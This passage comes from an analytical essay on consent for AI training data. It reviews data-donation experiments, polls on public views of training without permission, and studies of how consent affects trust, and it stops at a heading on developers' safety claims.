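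Individuals have fewer options. Deleting old posts doesn't remove the copies developers already have, and it takes the posts away from human readers too. The protest at Stack Overflow involved only a few hundred people, by the company's estimate. Artists can also alter their pictures. Patringenaru, writing for the University of California, describes Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that masks a picture so that AI systems interpret it as something different. Related tools aim to spoil the training of any model that learns from the altered picture. Unlike a line in robots.txt, the alteration stays with the picture when a fan reposts it, but it cannot protect a version that crawlers collected earlier.

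Demand for protection is much higher than the use of robots.txt suggests. In the survey of artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 96 per cent said they would use a tool that could block AI crawling, but only 6 of 182 had used robots.txt. Most did not trust AI companies to respect the file.

Longpre and colleagues expect that some small contributors will leave the open web and post only on sites that require a login. That would keep out many crawlers, but the platform would then decide who can use the posts, and it might license them as Reddit did.

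## Data given on purpose: donation research

Some contributors withdraw their work, but others hand over data when asked, which researchers call data donation. The illustrator could donate her chatbot conversations about her injured hand. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and she can pass it to a university that studies hand injuries. Getting a copy may take a month. Her right to move the data elsewhere covers what she typed and what the company recorded about her behaviour, but not what it inferred from that data.

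Donation comes closer to informed and specific consent than any other way researchers and developers get data. Studies of it are therefore some of the best evidence on how people respond when asked for their data, although most of these studies collected data for research, not for training AI.

### Why people give

Skatova and Goulding (2019), in *Psychology of personal data donation*, asked 1,300 people, mostly British students, whether they would donate their supermarket loyalty card records to health research. About 54 per cent said they were likely to, 31 per cent said they were not, and the rest were undecided. The researchers randomly varied the recipient. The share likely to donate was 51 per cent for a famous cancer charity, 50 per cent for a university medical school and 60 per cent for an unnamed health organisation, so a well-known name did not help.

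Respondents also rated possible reasons for donating, which fell into three groups. A sense of social duty was by far the best predictor of willingness. Wanting to understand the purpose weakly predicted it, and self-interest predicted unwillingness.

These results are easy to misread. Several of the duty statements began "I would donate my loyalty card(s) data", so anyone who agreed with them had nearly answered the main question. The statements about purpose averaged four out of five; nearly everyone cared about purpose, so it could not distinguish willing people from unwilling ones. "Self-interest" covered guilt, praise and reputation but not money. *Donating Health Data to Research*, a later study of people who track their own health, found that personal motives made them more willing to donate. It suggests that the different samples may explain why the two studies disagree, since self-trackers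 already use their data for their own ends.

### The Swiss ballot experiment

Most Swiss citizens can vote on ballot proposals several times a year. A chatbot that explains the proposals would probably improve if trained on residents' real questions, but those questions can reveal political views, which Swiss law treats as sensitive. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) tested whether better consent screens would make people more willing to donate such conversations to train an open-source Swiss model.

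The participants were adults living in Switzerland, recruited in January and early February 2026. About half came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and the rest came from a survey company and received three francs each. Participants put at least two questions about upcoming votes to a chatbot that ran on Apertus, the Swiss universities' model. The site then showed them one of four screens, chosen at random, asking them to donate their anonymised conversation.

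The plain screen had a short description and two buttons, to donate or to decline. A second version added a "data nutrition label", modelled on food packaging, which showed who built the model, where its data came from, how it protected privacy and how it produced answers. A third added a dashboard with four settings: how much of the conversation to share, for what purpose, where to store it and for how long. Participants had to fill in all four before the buttons worked. The last version had both the label and the dashboard.

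| Screen | People | Donated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 50 | 45 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 48 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 53 | 93.0% |
| All | 205 | 188 | 91.7% |

Neither feature made a detectable difference to donations, although Wildemann and Ambach had predicted that each would raise them and that the two would work best together. The donation was simulated. Participants believed the choice was real when they made it, but the system never stored their conversations, and the researchers explained this at the end.

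The null result is hard to interpret because of a ceiling effect. If 90 per cent of people donate on the plain screen, no feature can add more than ten percentage points. The researchers had planned for an effect that at least doubled the odds of donating. If half of people donate on the plain screen, doubling the odds raises the rate to 67 per cent, which is easy to detect. At 90 per cent, doubling the odds from nine to one to eighteen to one raises the rate only to 94.7 per cent. With about 100 people in each group, the study had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise that small.

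The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and concluded that the features had no effect. This conclusion is too strong. Their alternative hypothesis allowed the donation rate in each group to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which gives most of the weight to large differences. The data are evidence against large differences but don't rule out small ones. By a rough calculation, the dashboard could have done anything from lowering the donation rate by five percentage points to raising it by ten.

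Careful consent did not scare most donors away here, even when people had to answer four questions first. The experiment is less useful as evidence about transparency, because people who saw the label did not feel noticeably better informed than those who did not. The plain description had apparently satisfied them already.

The dashboard made people feel more in control. Of the 102 people who saw it, 68 per cent allowed academic research only, 69 per cent wanted storage in Switzerland or the EU, and 60 per cent wanted the data deleted once the research had served its purpose. They were less restrictive about content, with 74 per cent agreeing to share the whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers. The researchers assigned the screens at random, so the people who saw only two buttons probably had similar wishes, but their "yes" did not record them. The dashboard did not visibly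 reduce donations.

Several features of the study probably raised the rate. People had volunteered for research described as supporting Swiss democracy, and refusing may have felt awkward. When 120 of them explained what had mattered most, the most common themes were improving AI, supporting democracy, helping research and the belief that the conversation was not personal. That last belief conflicts with how the law treats political questions. Wildemann and Ambach left out 79 of the 291 people who started the survey because they did not finish it. Even if all 79 had refused, about two-thirds of the 291 would still have donated. Recruiting friends and colleagues does not explain the rate, since 93 per cent of the survey company's participants donated.

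### Real data and real money

Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They asked a control group to donate a copy of their X data for free and offered the others money. In the first experiment, payment raised willingness to share by 12 to 25 percentage points. Offering $1 to $1.75 in the data marketplace brought in no more people than offering 25 cents to $1.

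To discourage inflated prices, the researchers asked each person for the lowest price they would accept and compared it with a random figure. The sale would go ahead only if the person's price was no higher than that figure, so asking for more than they wanted could only lose them the sale. Some participants considered a single buyer, and others an online marketplace with many buyers. The marketplace raised willingness by a further 6.8 points. Nearly two-thirds of its participants named a price within the suggested range, which the researchers compare with the $5 to $10 that earlier studies had paid.

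That comparison understates what a seller could earn, because a marketplace sale required at least 25 buyers. Someone who asked for 50 cents per buyer could expect at least $12.50. The suggested range may also have influenced which answers people thought were reasonable. No data changed hands, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

In the second experiment, people were 5.5 points less willing to sell to private companies than to university researchers, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment covered only small and medium-sized companies, so the result may not apply to Meta or Google. A tool that removed sensitive details before the data left the user's computer made no significant difference.

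Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, collected real data, though only from graduate students at their own design school in Chicago. They invited 24 students to donate their anonymised institutional calendars without payment, after the students had explored charts of the data for about 15 minutes on average. Five of the eight students whose charts compared their calendar with their own past weeks donated, as did seven of the eight who saw it compared with other students' calendars and three of the eight who saw it merged into the school's overall pattern.

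The differences were not statistically significant, and with eight people in a group they depend on a few people's decisions. The nine refusals among the 24 participants are more striking, because the school's administration already had access to the calendars. Four of those nine said they knew enough to decide, so at least some refusals were informed. The version that stressed the collective benefit did worst, though it might have done best if duty were the main motive for giving.

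Chatbot conversations are more intimate than calendars. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to request their histories from OpenAI and donate them. The resulting collection, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations from 300 people. Each person received $5 for their conversations, or about one cent per conversation, plus $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional extras such as uploaded files. Health and finance were the most common topics.

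Karnam and colleagues explained the risks to participants and obtained their explicit consent. They did not collect the file of profile details, but people often identify themselves in what they type. The researchers promised to delete the data they did collect within three years of the project's end. They sorted the conversations by topic using a model from OpenAI, which already had the conversations. The paper does not report how many people saw the request and declined, so the study shows that 300 people accepted these terms but not how common such people are.

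For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and offered $20 to anyone who also submitted chat logs. Donors had to install a browser extension, but they could choose which conversations to send and remove sensitive passages. Only 237 users, or 21 per cent, submitted logs.

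| Study | Data | Recipient | Payment for data | Real handover | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skatova and Goulding | Loyalty card records | Health researchers or charity | None | No | 54% |
| Wildemann and Ambach | Questions about ballots | Swiss AI project | None | No, but participants thought so | 91.7% |
| Alizadeh and Gilardi, first experiment | X archive | Researchers | None, or from 25 cents | No | 67% |
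| Chen and Pino | Calendar | Participants' own school | None | Yes | 62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI logs | Researchers | $20 | Yes | 21% |

The lowest donation rate came with the highest payment, but this does not mean that money puts people off. The companion logs were the most private data in the table and took the most effort to supply. Romantic or intimate role play appeared in 68 per cent of the donated sessions. Swiss participants, by contrast, only had to press a button to share a few questions they had typed minutes earlier.

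### Who gives

Zhang and colleagues had survey answers from everyone, so they could compare the people who donated logs with those who did not. Single people, long-standing users and those who said they confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate. People with higher well-being were less likely to. Heavier users also had lower odds of donating in the regression, which held the other factors constant, although the researchers describe donors as the heavier users in their written summary.

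A collection of donated companion chats would therefore include too many confessions and not enough conversations by contented people. A model trained on it would misrepresent how people use companions, even though every donor had agreed. On average, the donors also had more to lose from a leak than non-donors.

Researchers can partly correct for this. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and then adjusts the results for it. But they based the estimate only on gender, age, relationship status and length of use. They left out well-being and openness, which also distinguished donors, so much of the distortion may remain. A developer who doesn't survey the people who refuse to donate could not make even this correction.

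In the Swiss study, older people were less likely to donate and more educated people were more likely to, but only 17 people refused, too few for a reliable picture of who they were.

### Telling people that they are training AI

Consent can also change what people do. Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a low offer costs her money.

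For *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments and told some players that their choices would teach an AI to play the game. Those players rejected unfair offers more often. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had stopped, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool warned that the players may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour, and that the experiment may just have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers.

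Two later experiments, reported in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), came closer to a real consent screen. In the first, some players could choose whether their data would train AI, and some of them were offered an explanation of how. Most opted in, and most did not read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In the second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

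Part of the difference may arise because people who care a lot about fairness are more likely both to open an explanation and to refuse an unfair offer. The 2024 experiments are better evidence that information itself changes behaviour, because their players did not choose whether to hear about the training.

On the less strict view of informed consent, the players who skipped the explanation had consented, since they had a fair chance to read it. But they behaved as if nobody had told them anything. A high opt-in rate is therefore weak evidence that people understood what they agreed to, at least when the stakes are a few dollars.

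The mixture of readers and non-readers is itself a problem for a developer. Suppose a quarter of people read the notice, and readers reject 60 per cent of unfair offers while everyone else rejects 40 per cent. A model trained on all of them would learn to reject 45 per cent, a rate that matches neither group. If the developer then redesigned the notice so that half of people read it, the figure would rise to 50 per cent even though nobody's views on fairness had changed.

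Whether that makes the data worse depends on the model's purpose. A developer trying to predict how people bargain when nobody is watching would want choices made without thinking about AI. A model that advises people may do better learning from those who knew they were teaching it and acted accordingly. Treiman pointed out that others could have less benign aims than fairness, and an informed contributor who resents the training could mislead the model on purpose.

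Asking people for consent can change the content only of material they have not yet made. The illustrator's heron drawing will stay the same whatever she says about training, though her answer may decide whether it is in the collection. But if she knows that a developer will train on her next conversation with a chatbot, she might leave out her symptoms, for instance. Karnam and colleagues collected old conversations partly for this reason. They contrast their collection, InVivoGPT, with WildChat, whose users knew in advance that the service would share their chats. InVivoGPT conversations average six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among a sample of WildChat's most active users, though the two services differ in other ways too. Collecting old conversations avoids this change in behaviour, but the people who choose to donate may still differ from those who don't.

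People may also stop sharing work altogether. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research by Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and colleagues on this possibility and concludes that it raises questions about the future supply of varied, high-quality training data.

### From 91.7 per cent to 7 per cent

In noyb's poll of German Meta users, 7 per cent wanted their personal data used for AI training. The contrast with the Swiss 91.7 per cent doesn't establish that people happily share data with a university but refuse a corporation, because the recipient is only one of many differences between the two studies.

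| | Swiss experiment | German poll |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A non-commercial research project | Meta |
| Purpose | Improving an open-source model for public use | Developing Meta's AI |
| Data | A few questions about ballots, just typed | Personal data on Facebook and Instagram |
| Anonymity | Researchers promised it | The question was about personal data |
| Sample | 205 volunteers for an academic study | 1,000 Meta users |
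| What people did | Pressed a button they thought was real | Gave an opinion |
| Possible answers | Donate or decline | Want it, do not want it, do not care |
| Who asked | Researchers who hoped people would donate | A pollster working for a critic of Meta |

Nearly all of these differences would tend to raise the Swiss figure. People who say they worry about privacy also often hand over their data anyway, so some of the Germans who said no might have pressed "donate" on a friendly screen.

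The answer options alone affect the result a good deal. If the 27 per cent of Germans who did not care had been offered only yes or no, and all of them had said yes, the figure would have reached its upper limit of 34 per cent, five times the headline number.

The Swiss dashboard isolates the effect of purpose better, because the same people were deciding about the same data at the same time. Although 93 per cent of those who saw it donated, 68 per cent allowed only academic research, so at most about a third accepted any commercial use. Alizadeh and Gilardi found a much smaller gap between researchers and companies, but they offered money and excluded the largest firms.

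The Swiss result is therefore not evidence that Meta's users would have agreed, and noyb's poll is not evidence that people reject AI training regardless of who does it. Researchers could measure how much the recipient matters by showing the Swiss screen to a random sample of Facebook users, with Meta's name on it for half of them and a university's name for the other half.

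## Whether consent changes what the public thinks

The second of the four claims is that the public sees training without consent as illegitimate. The third is that this lowers people's trust in AI developers. Polls can partly test the second claim. The third is about cause and effect, so testing it takes an experiment in which different groups are told different things about how a developer got its data.

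### What pollsters asked

The highest figure for opposition comes from a university survey. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who develop AI) whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90 per cent said no and 4 per cent said yes, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent of practitioners.

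Nearly two-thirds of the AI practitioners objected to the way most large models get their text. The difference between practitioners and the public is also smaller than it looks. A randomly chosen practitioner would have given a more permissive answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 63 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent.

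The 90 per cent probably overstates opposition in the wider public. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. People who choose to answer a survey about AI on Reddit presumably have stronger opinions about it than those who don't. Most respondents were European, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology. They were also more pessimistic about AI than most people. Only 10 per cent expected it to do good in the long run, compared with 17 per cent of the public in an American survey by the Pew Research Center.

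The American polling company Verasight ran and paid for its own survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight's *People worry about ethics in AI training data* reports that 77 per cent were concerned about "ethical sourcing of AI training data". That figure combines three degrees of concern, and includes 29 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Respondents could also answer that they were not concerned or did not know the topic. The phrase "ethical sourcing" could refer to consent, but also to the wages of the people who label data. Few people like to say they are unconcerned about ethics, which may have raised the figure.

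Australians gave a similar answer about copyright. In January 2026, 72 per cent of 2,010 adults surveyed were concerned about copyright issues arising from AI training, according to Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026). The report appeared under the name SafeAI.org.au on the website of Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation, and does not identify who paid for the research.

Freshwater Strategy (2026) got a very different result when it polled British voters for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that people who would let AI models "learn from" publicly available online content outnumbered those who would not by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among AI users. These margins do not show whether supporters were a majority,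 since a 14-point margin could mean 57 to 43 or 40 to 26. CCIA also reports that 68 per cent of voters use AI assistants. If those are the AI users it means, the other 32 per cent must have opposed the idea by about 35 points.

In May 2024, the polling company YouGov ran a larger survey of 12,876 US adults on its own initiative. It asked whether companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Of those surveyed, 44 per cent were opposed and 20 per cent were in favour, and Republicans and Democrats answered similarly. YouGov also ran a British poll for a publisher that would gain from licensing fees. According to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, 67 per cent of 2,221 adults thought AI companies should pay for what they had used, and 9 per cent thought they should not.

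| Poll | Sponsor | Wording or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin, public group | A British public research funder supported Loakman | Companies training on "publicly available data" "without explicit informed consent" | 4% for, 90% against |
| YouGov, US | YouGov | Companies training on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data" | 20% for, 44% against |
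| Freshwater Strategy, UK | CCIA, a technology trade group | AI models allowed to "learn from" publicly available content | Supporters ahead by 14 points |
| YouGov, UK | Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher | Companies paying creators for what they used | 67% for, 9% against |
| Verasight, US | Verasight | "Ethical sourcing of AI training data" | 77% concerned, 12% not |
| Talbot Mills Research, Australia | Not named | "Copyright issues stemming from the training that AI models require" | 72% concerned |

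### How much the wording explains

Only Loakman and Lin's question mentions consent, and it gives no reason why anyone might want the training to happen. "Explicit informed consent" is the standard for surgery and medical trials, and many ordinary practices would poll badly if described as lacking it. For example, search engines copy web pages without it, but most site owners would be upset if a search engine left them out.

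CCIA's summary of its poll goes the other way. The summary argues for copyright reform, but its sentence on what voters would allow mentions neither consent nor copyright. That sentence also says that models "learn" from content, whereas YouGov's wording is that companies "train" on it. Matthew Sinclair, who heads CCIA's London office, also used "learn" in evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament. When a member asked him whether copyright holders should be paid, he replied that everybody learns from publicly available information and that AI models do the same. Whether training resembles a student's learning is one of the main points in dispute in the moral argument about the illustrator's heron, so a poll question that uses the word partly assumes one side's answer.

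Net support (supporters minus opponents) in the three polls about permission was minus 86 for Loakman and Lin, minus 24 for YouGov and plus 14 for Freshwater. Wording probably accounts for a good part of that 100-point range, but not all of it. The YouGov and Freshwater polls come from different countries and are almost two years apart, during which many more people started using chatbots. Loakman and Lin's result also reflects whom they recruited. Separating these effects would require asking two random halves of the same sample differently worded questions, which none of these polls did.

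The results of both polls match their sponsors' interests. The trade group found support for looser rules, and the publisher found support for payment. This doesn't mean that either poll was dishonest, but a sponsor chooses the question, whether to publish the answer, and whom to ask. For example, an earlier poll for the same trade group, CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025), surveyed 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI industry, and 99 per cent of them said that AI development relies on mining publicly available data.

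Campaigns can also make consultation responses less representative of the public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more than 3,000 of the responses to the British government's copyright consultation used template letters. TechRadar nevertheless presented the 3 per cent support for the government's plan among respondents as the view of the public.

Some of the disagreement disappears when permission and payment are treated as separate questions. Someone could let AI models learn from the web, as Freshwater's respondents on balance would, and still want the companies to pay, as two-thirds of YouGov's British respondents did. Australians said something similar in focus groups that Talbot Mills Research ran in May 2026. In all six groups, the most popular proposal was a capped fee modelled on radio, which companies would pay and a scheme would share among artists. Participants compared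 it to Spotify. They mostly reasoned that the companies should pay because they would profit, and they were more interested in a workable compromise than in defending current copyright law.

A fee of that kind does not require anyone's consent, so if it would satisfy many of the people who object to AI training, their objection is about fairness rather than control over their own work. There is decent evidence that more people dislike unpaid, unlicensed training than like it, and noyb's poll of Meta users supports this. The evidence that they dislike it because nobody asked permission is weaker, since it depends largely on Loakman and Lin's question and sample.

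### Why disapproval need not become distrust

Suppose a pollster calls the illustrator's neighbour and asks whether he approves of how chatbots get their text. He has never thought about it, but the question sounds serious and he says he disapproves. The next day he asks a chatbot how to clean his fishing reel. His answer to the pollster was sincere, but we can learn little from it about whether he now trusts the chatbot's developer less.

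In YouGov's American poll, 28 per cent thought AI companies rarely or never have permission for the material they use, and 22 per cent thought they always or usually do. The other half chose an answer in between or did not know. In Talbot Mills Research's focus groups of June 2026, at least half of each group had heard that companies train on creative work without permission or payment. People who have only just heard of a practice can easily change their opinion of it when a question is worded differently.

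Many people who disapprove of how AI training data is collected still use the products. More than half of Loakman and Lin's public group used chatbots in their free time, and 90 per cent of the group objected to training without consent, so at least 40 per cent must have done both. In Australia, 58 per cent used AI and 72 per cent worried about copyright, so at least 30 per cent did both. This shows that disapproval often isn't strong enough to change behaviour, perhaps because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would do nothing for the artists. It doesn't show trust in the company behind the chatbot, since people may use it for recipes and tell it nothing private.

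Consent is not usually people's main worry about AI. Talbot Mills Research asked Australians about 17 concerns, and copyright came 14th, level with students cheating and people using AI for companionship. Misinformation and crime came top with 84 per cent each. About half of respondents were "very concerned" about those two, against roughly 35 per cent for copyright. However, respondents rated each concern separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

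In its focus groups of May 2026, the firm did make people choose, asking 34 participants which three of eight areas would increase their trust in AI if someone took action on them. Privacy and the misuse of data was the most common choice in every group. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to linking data with trust, but the list did not include copyright or training data. Participants were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

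The link is much clearer for people whose work is at stake. In *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026), sound designers judged whether AI tools were legitimate by how open the makers were about their training data and its sources. They described their reluctance to use the tools as a reasonable professional response, not fear of technology. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a queer fan artist compared training without consent to tracing another artist's drawing, which their community forbids without permission or credit. The artist thought a generator trained on a consensual dataset would be more ethical.

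Another artist in those interviews complained of having no way to opt out, but would not have been satisfied with an opt-out because they did not trust developers to respect it. Existing distrust could also lead the public to dismiss offers of consent. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 83 per cent of the public group thought AI was currently bad for society. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens jobs will readily condemn its training data as well. Even if a poll found that people who disapprove of data collection trust developers less, it would not show which attitude caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

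### What experiments say about legitimacy

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person is told. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys of 384 to 538 people each. Participants read dozens of short scenarios about decisions, such as whether a grocery store hires an applicant, whether an insurer pays a claim or which songs go into a playlist. Software varied the details at random. After each scenario, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from minus 100 to plus 100 whose numbers they could not see.

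The researchers varied the information behind the decision. Some stories revealed that the decision was partly based on the person's race, and others that it depended on the day of the week. Compared with stories in which it depended on the person's online activity, using race lowered the rating by 40 to 47 points, depending on the survey, and using the day of the week lowered it by 23 to 35.

Safeguards had much smaller effects. In the survey that tested them on their own, a right to appeal scored 4.5 points higher than a notice that a computer program had made the decision. An outside audit scored 3 points lower than the notice, and human oversight and an impact assessment each scored 6 to 7 points lower. Martin and Waldman had expected every safeguard to help. Appeals helped more when the outcome was bad, raising the average rating from minus 4 to plus 18. But no safeguard made up for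 the use of race. Decisions with a good outcome averaged plus 33. When race had played a part they averaged minus 34, and a right to appeal raised this only to minus 25.

A notice may have little effect because it neither changes the decision nor gives the person a way to contest it. The study's design probably also contributed. Almost all the stories began by explaining that a computer program makes the decision, so the notice told readers nothing new.

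This study is less relevant to training data than it can seem. Martin and Waldman use "data inputs" to mean the facts that a program considers when it decides about somebody. They did not vary where the developer had got its training data, and they measured the legitimacy of single decisions, not trust in a company. Their results still raise the question of whether people regard taking data without asking as a moral fault, like using race, or as a missing formality, like failing to give notice. If they see it as a moral fault, it could lower a developer's legitimacy rating by dozens of points that no procedure would restore. If they see it as a missing formality, it might barely lower the rating.

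### What experiments say about trust

Information about training data can affect trust. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 participants a sample of faces from the supposed training data of "Emotion Reader", a made-up program that supposedly recognised facial expressions. Half the participants saw faces with correct labels. The others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with happy faces marked as sad and sad faces as happy.

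Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible trusted the program more. The researchers estimate that, by making the data seem more credible, correct labels raised belief in the program's reliability by 0.66 points, emotional trust by 1.46 and willingness to follow its advice by 1.97. These estimates are less certain than the effect on credibility because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not people's beliefs about credibility. The gain in perceived reliability disappeared when participants saw the program misread Black faces but read white faces correctly.

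But wrong labels are evidence that a program will work badly, whereas a lack of consent isn't. An image generator learns as much from a heron picture taken without the illustrator's consent as from one she gave willingly. Finding out that she did not agree gives people no reason to doubt that the generator will work, though it may give them reason to doubt that its maker will treat them well. We therefore cannot use an experiment on labelling errors to estimate how large the effect of missing consent would be.

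The study did offer one group a choice. The researchers invited these 107 people to label some faces themselves and told them they could skip the task. All of them labelled the faces, and 96 per cent thought afterwards that they had been obliged to. People who design consent screens face the same difficulty, because users don't always notice that they have a choice.

Research in a different area, the disclosure of AI use, supports the link from legitimacy to trust. In written interviews for *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), people questioned whether such use was legitimate. A later experiment with short scenarios found that disclosing AI use made the conduct seem less typical, then less committed and then less authentic, which reduced trust. A replication gave the same result.

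This supports the general idea behind the third claim, that people lose trust in those they see as breaking accepted norms. But the conduct here was using AI, and the sources of its training data played no part. If honesty about a disliked practice reduces trust, a developer that published a frank account of how it scraped its data could lose more trust than one that scraped data the same way and kept quiet. Changes in trust would then be a poor guide to which developer deserved it.

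### The experiment that varied consent

Only one of the experiments described here varied consent and measured trust. The Swiss donation study varied its consent screens but mainly measured how many people donated. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg of Clemson University in South Carolina recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific. They asked each person to imagine joining 12 studies that involved talking to a chatbot, and analysed the answers of 157 people.

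Each study was a random combination of seven features: the topic, who ran the chatbot, how far researchers would anonymise the conversation, how long they would keep it, whether it would be used to train the model, who else could use it, and what consent they would seek before reusing it. With two to four versions of each feature, 864 combinations were possible. On consent, participants read one of four things:

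- that researchers would not ask again after the participant had joined;
- that they would inform participants of any further use;
- that they would inform them and let them opt out;
- that they would inform them and use the data only if they opted in.

Participants were least willing to join, and trusted the researchers least, when nobody would contact them again. Willingness and trust were higher in the other three versions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Consent changed trust by well under one point on a seven-point scale. Anonymity mattered far more. The test statistic for trust, which is larger when answers differ by more than chance would produce, was 465 for anonymity and 31 for consent.

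This evidence suggests that people want to know about further uses of their data but do not much care whether they can refuse. That seems to weaken the claim that consent matters, because being informed is only one part of consent. The result can still be reconciled with Martin and Waldman's finding that notices do little, since the Clemson participants read that researchers would tell them something they could not otherwise have known.

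Being able to refuse may matter more when the stakes are higher. When the data would identify people and be used to improve the model, participants reported more comfort and trust if they could opt in than if researchers only informed them. For medical conversations used to improve accuracy, trust was also highest when people could opt in. These patterns are plausible, but some could be due to chance. The seven features can be combined into 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so testing every combination against all six ratings would take 336 tests, and about 17 of those would look significant by chance alone. The combined effects are worth testing again before anyone relies on them.

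Model training had no detectable effect on trust. People were a little more willing to join when the chatbot would use their data to tailor its answers to them. The wording of the scenarios helps explain this, because they said that training might improve the accuracy of the chatbot's responses but did not mention a company that would profit. Whether the chatbot was ChatGPT or a fictional one from the National Science Foundation, an American public research funder, also made no overall difference. In a follow-up question, 84 per cent of participants did not know the difference between corporate and independent AI models, so the names may have meant little to many of them.

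The study also casts some doubt on the idea that legitimacy leads to trust. Participants rated how appropriate each study was, the closest of the six ratings to perceived legitimacy. Consent clearly affected trust but had only a weak effect on appropriateness. When the researchers used all the ratings together to predict who would join, comfort was by far the best predictor, trust contributed slightly and appropriateness added nothing. Asking people for consent may make them feel safer without changing whether they think the practice is right.

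These findings concern people who had knowingly joined a study, even in the version without further consent. The illustrator, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in anything when a crawler copied her heron. The participants also take part in online studies for money, so they are probably more relaxed than most people about handing over data. They rated their trust in researchers, not in an AI company.

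| Experiment | What varied | Was consent varied? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Waldman | Information used in a decision; safeguards | No | Legitimacy fell 40 to 47 points out of 200 for race; an appeal scored 1 to 8 points above a notice |
| Chen and Sundar | Accuracy of the labels in training data | No | Trust rose 0.7 to 2.0 points out of 7, through credibility |
| Schilke and Reimann | Whether people disclosed that they had used AI | No | Disclosure lowered trust |
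| Alzughbi and colleagues | Seven features of a study | Yes, for reuse of participants' own data | Trust rose by less than 1 point out of 7 if researchers informed or asked people again |

None of the four compares a model trained on data that people agreed to give with one trained on data that a developer took without asking. Researchers could make that comparison fairly easily by describing the same image generator to all participants and changing only the account of where its training pictures came from. One group would read that every artist had agreed, a second that artists could opt out, and a third that the developer had not asked. A fourth group, which would read nothing about the source of the pictures, is needed to tell whether consent raises trust or its absence lowers it. All participants would then rate whether the developer's conduct was justified and how far they would believe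 what it says. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all.

Even a clear result could not be applied directly to the public, because everyone in such an experiment reads about the data and most people outside it do not. Suppose that reading about unconsented training lowered trust by half a point on a seven-point scale. If believing that companies train without consent had the same effect outside the experiment, and only the 28 per cent in YouGov's poll who think companies rarely or never have permission believed it, average trust would be about 0.14 points lower than if nobody did. The loss would approach half a point only if almost everyone believed it.

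## Whether distrust over data weakens the trust that safety depends on

Even a large fall in trust would not necessarily make AI more dangerous. Someone who no longer trusts a company to treat artists fairly may still believe its warning that a new model can help criminals break into computers. The fourth claim, that lower trust in developers harms safety, concerns only the kinds of trust that affect how well people manage AI's risks.

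### Trust that affects safety

The trust that safety depends on includes belief in developers' safety claims. Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company, so officials, customers and journalists often have to take its word about what a model can do and how staff tested it. Safety also depends on confidence in regulators and independent testers, because their findings change little if nobody believes them, and on people's willingness to cooperate, for example by reporting a chatbot's dangerous answers or sharing conversations with researchers. This kind of trust does not include relying on a chatbot for everyday tasks such as suggesting a recipe.

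Distrust over data could affect safety by three routes:

- People infer from how a company got its data that its safety claims are unreliable too.
- People stop cooperating with developers, and perhaps with regulators who seem too close to them.
- People press for stricter rules.

Distrust over data could reduce cooperation, which would usually make risks harder to manage. It could also lead people to disbelieve safety claims, which does harm only when those claims are true. And it could create pressure for stricter rules, which may well make AI safer. Even if all three effects are real, their combined effect on safety could be good or bad.

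### From data practices to safety claims

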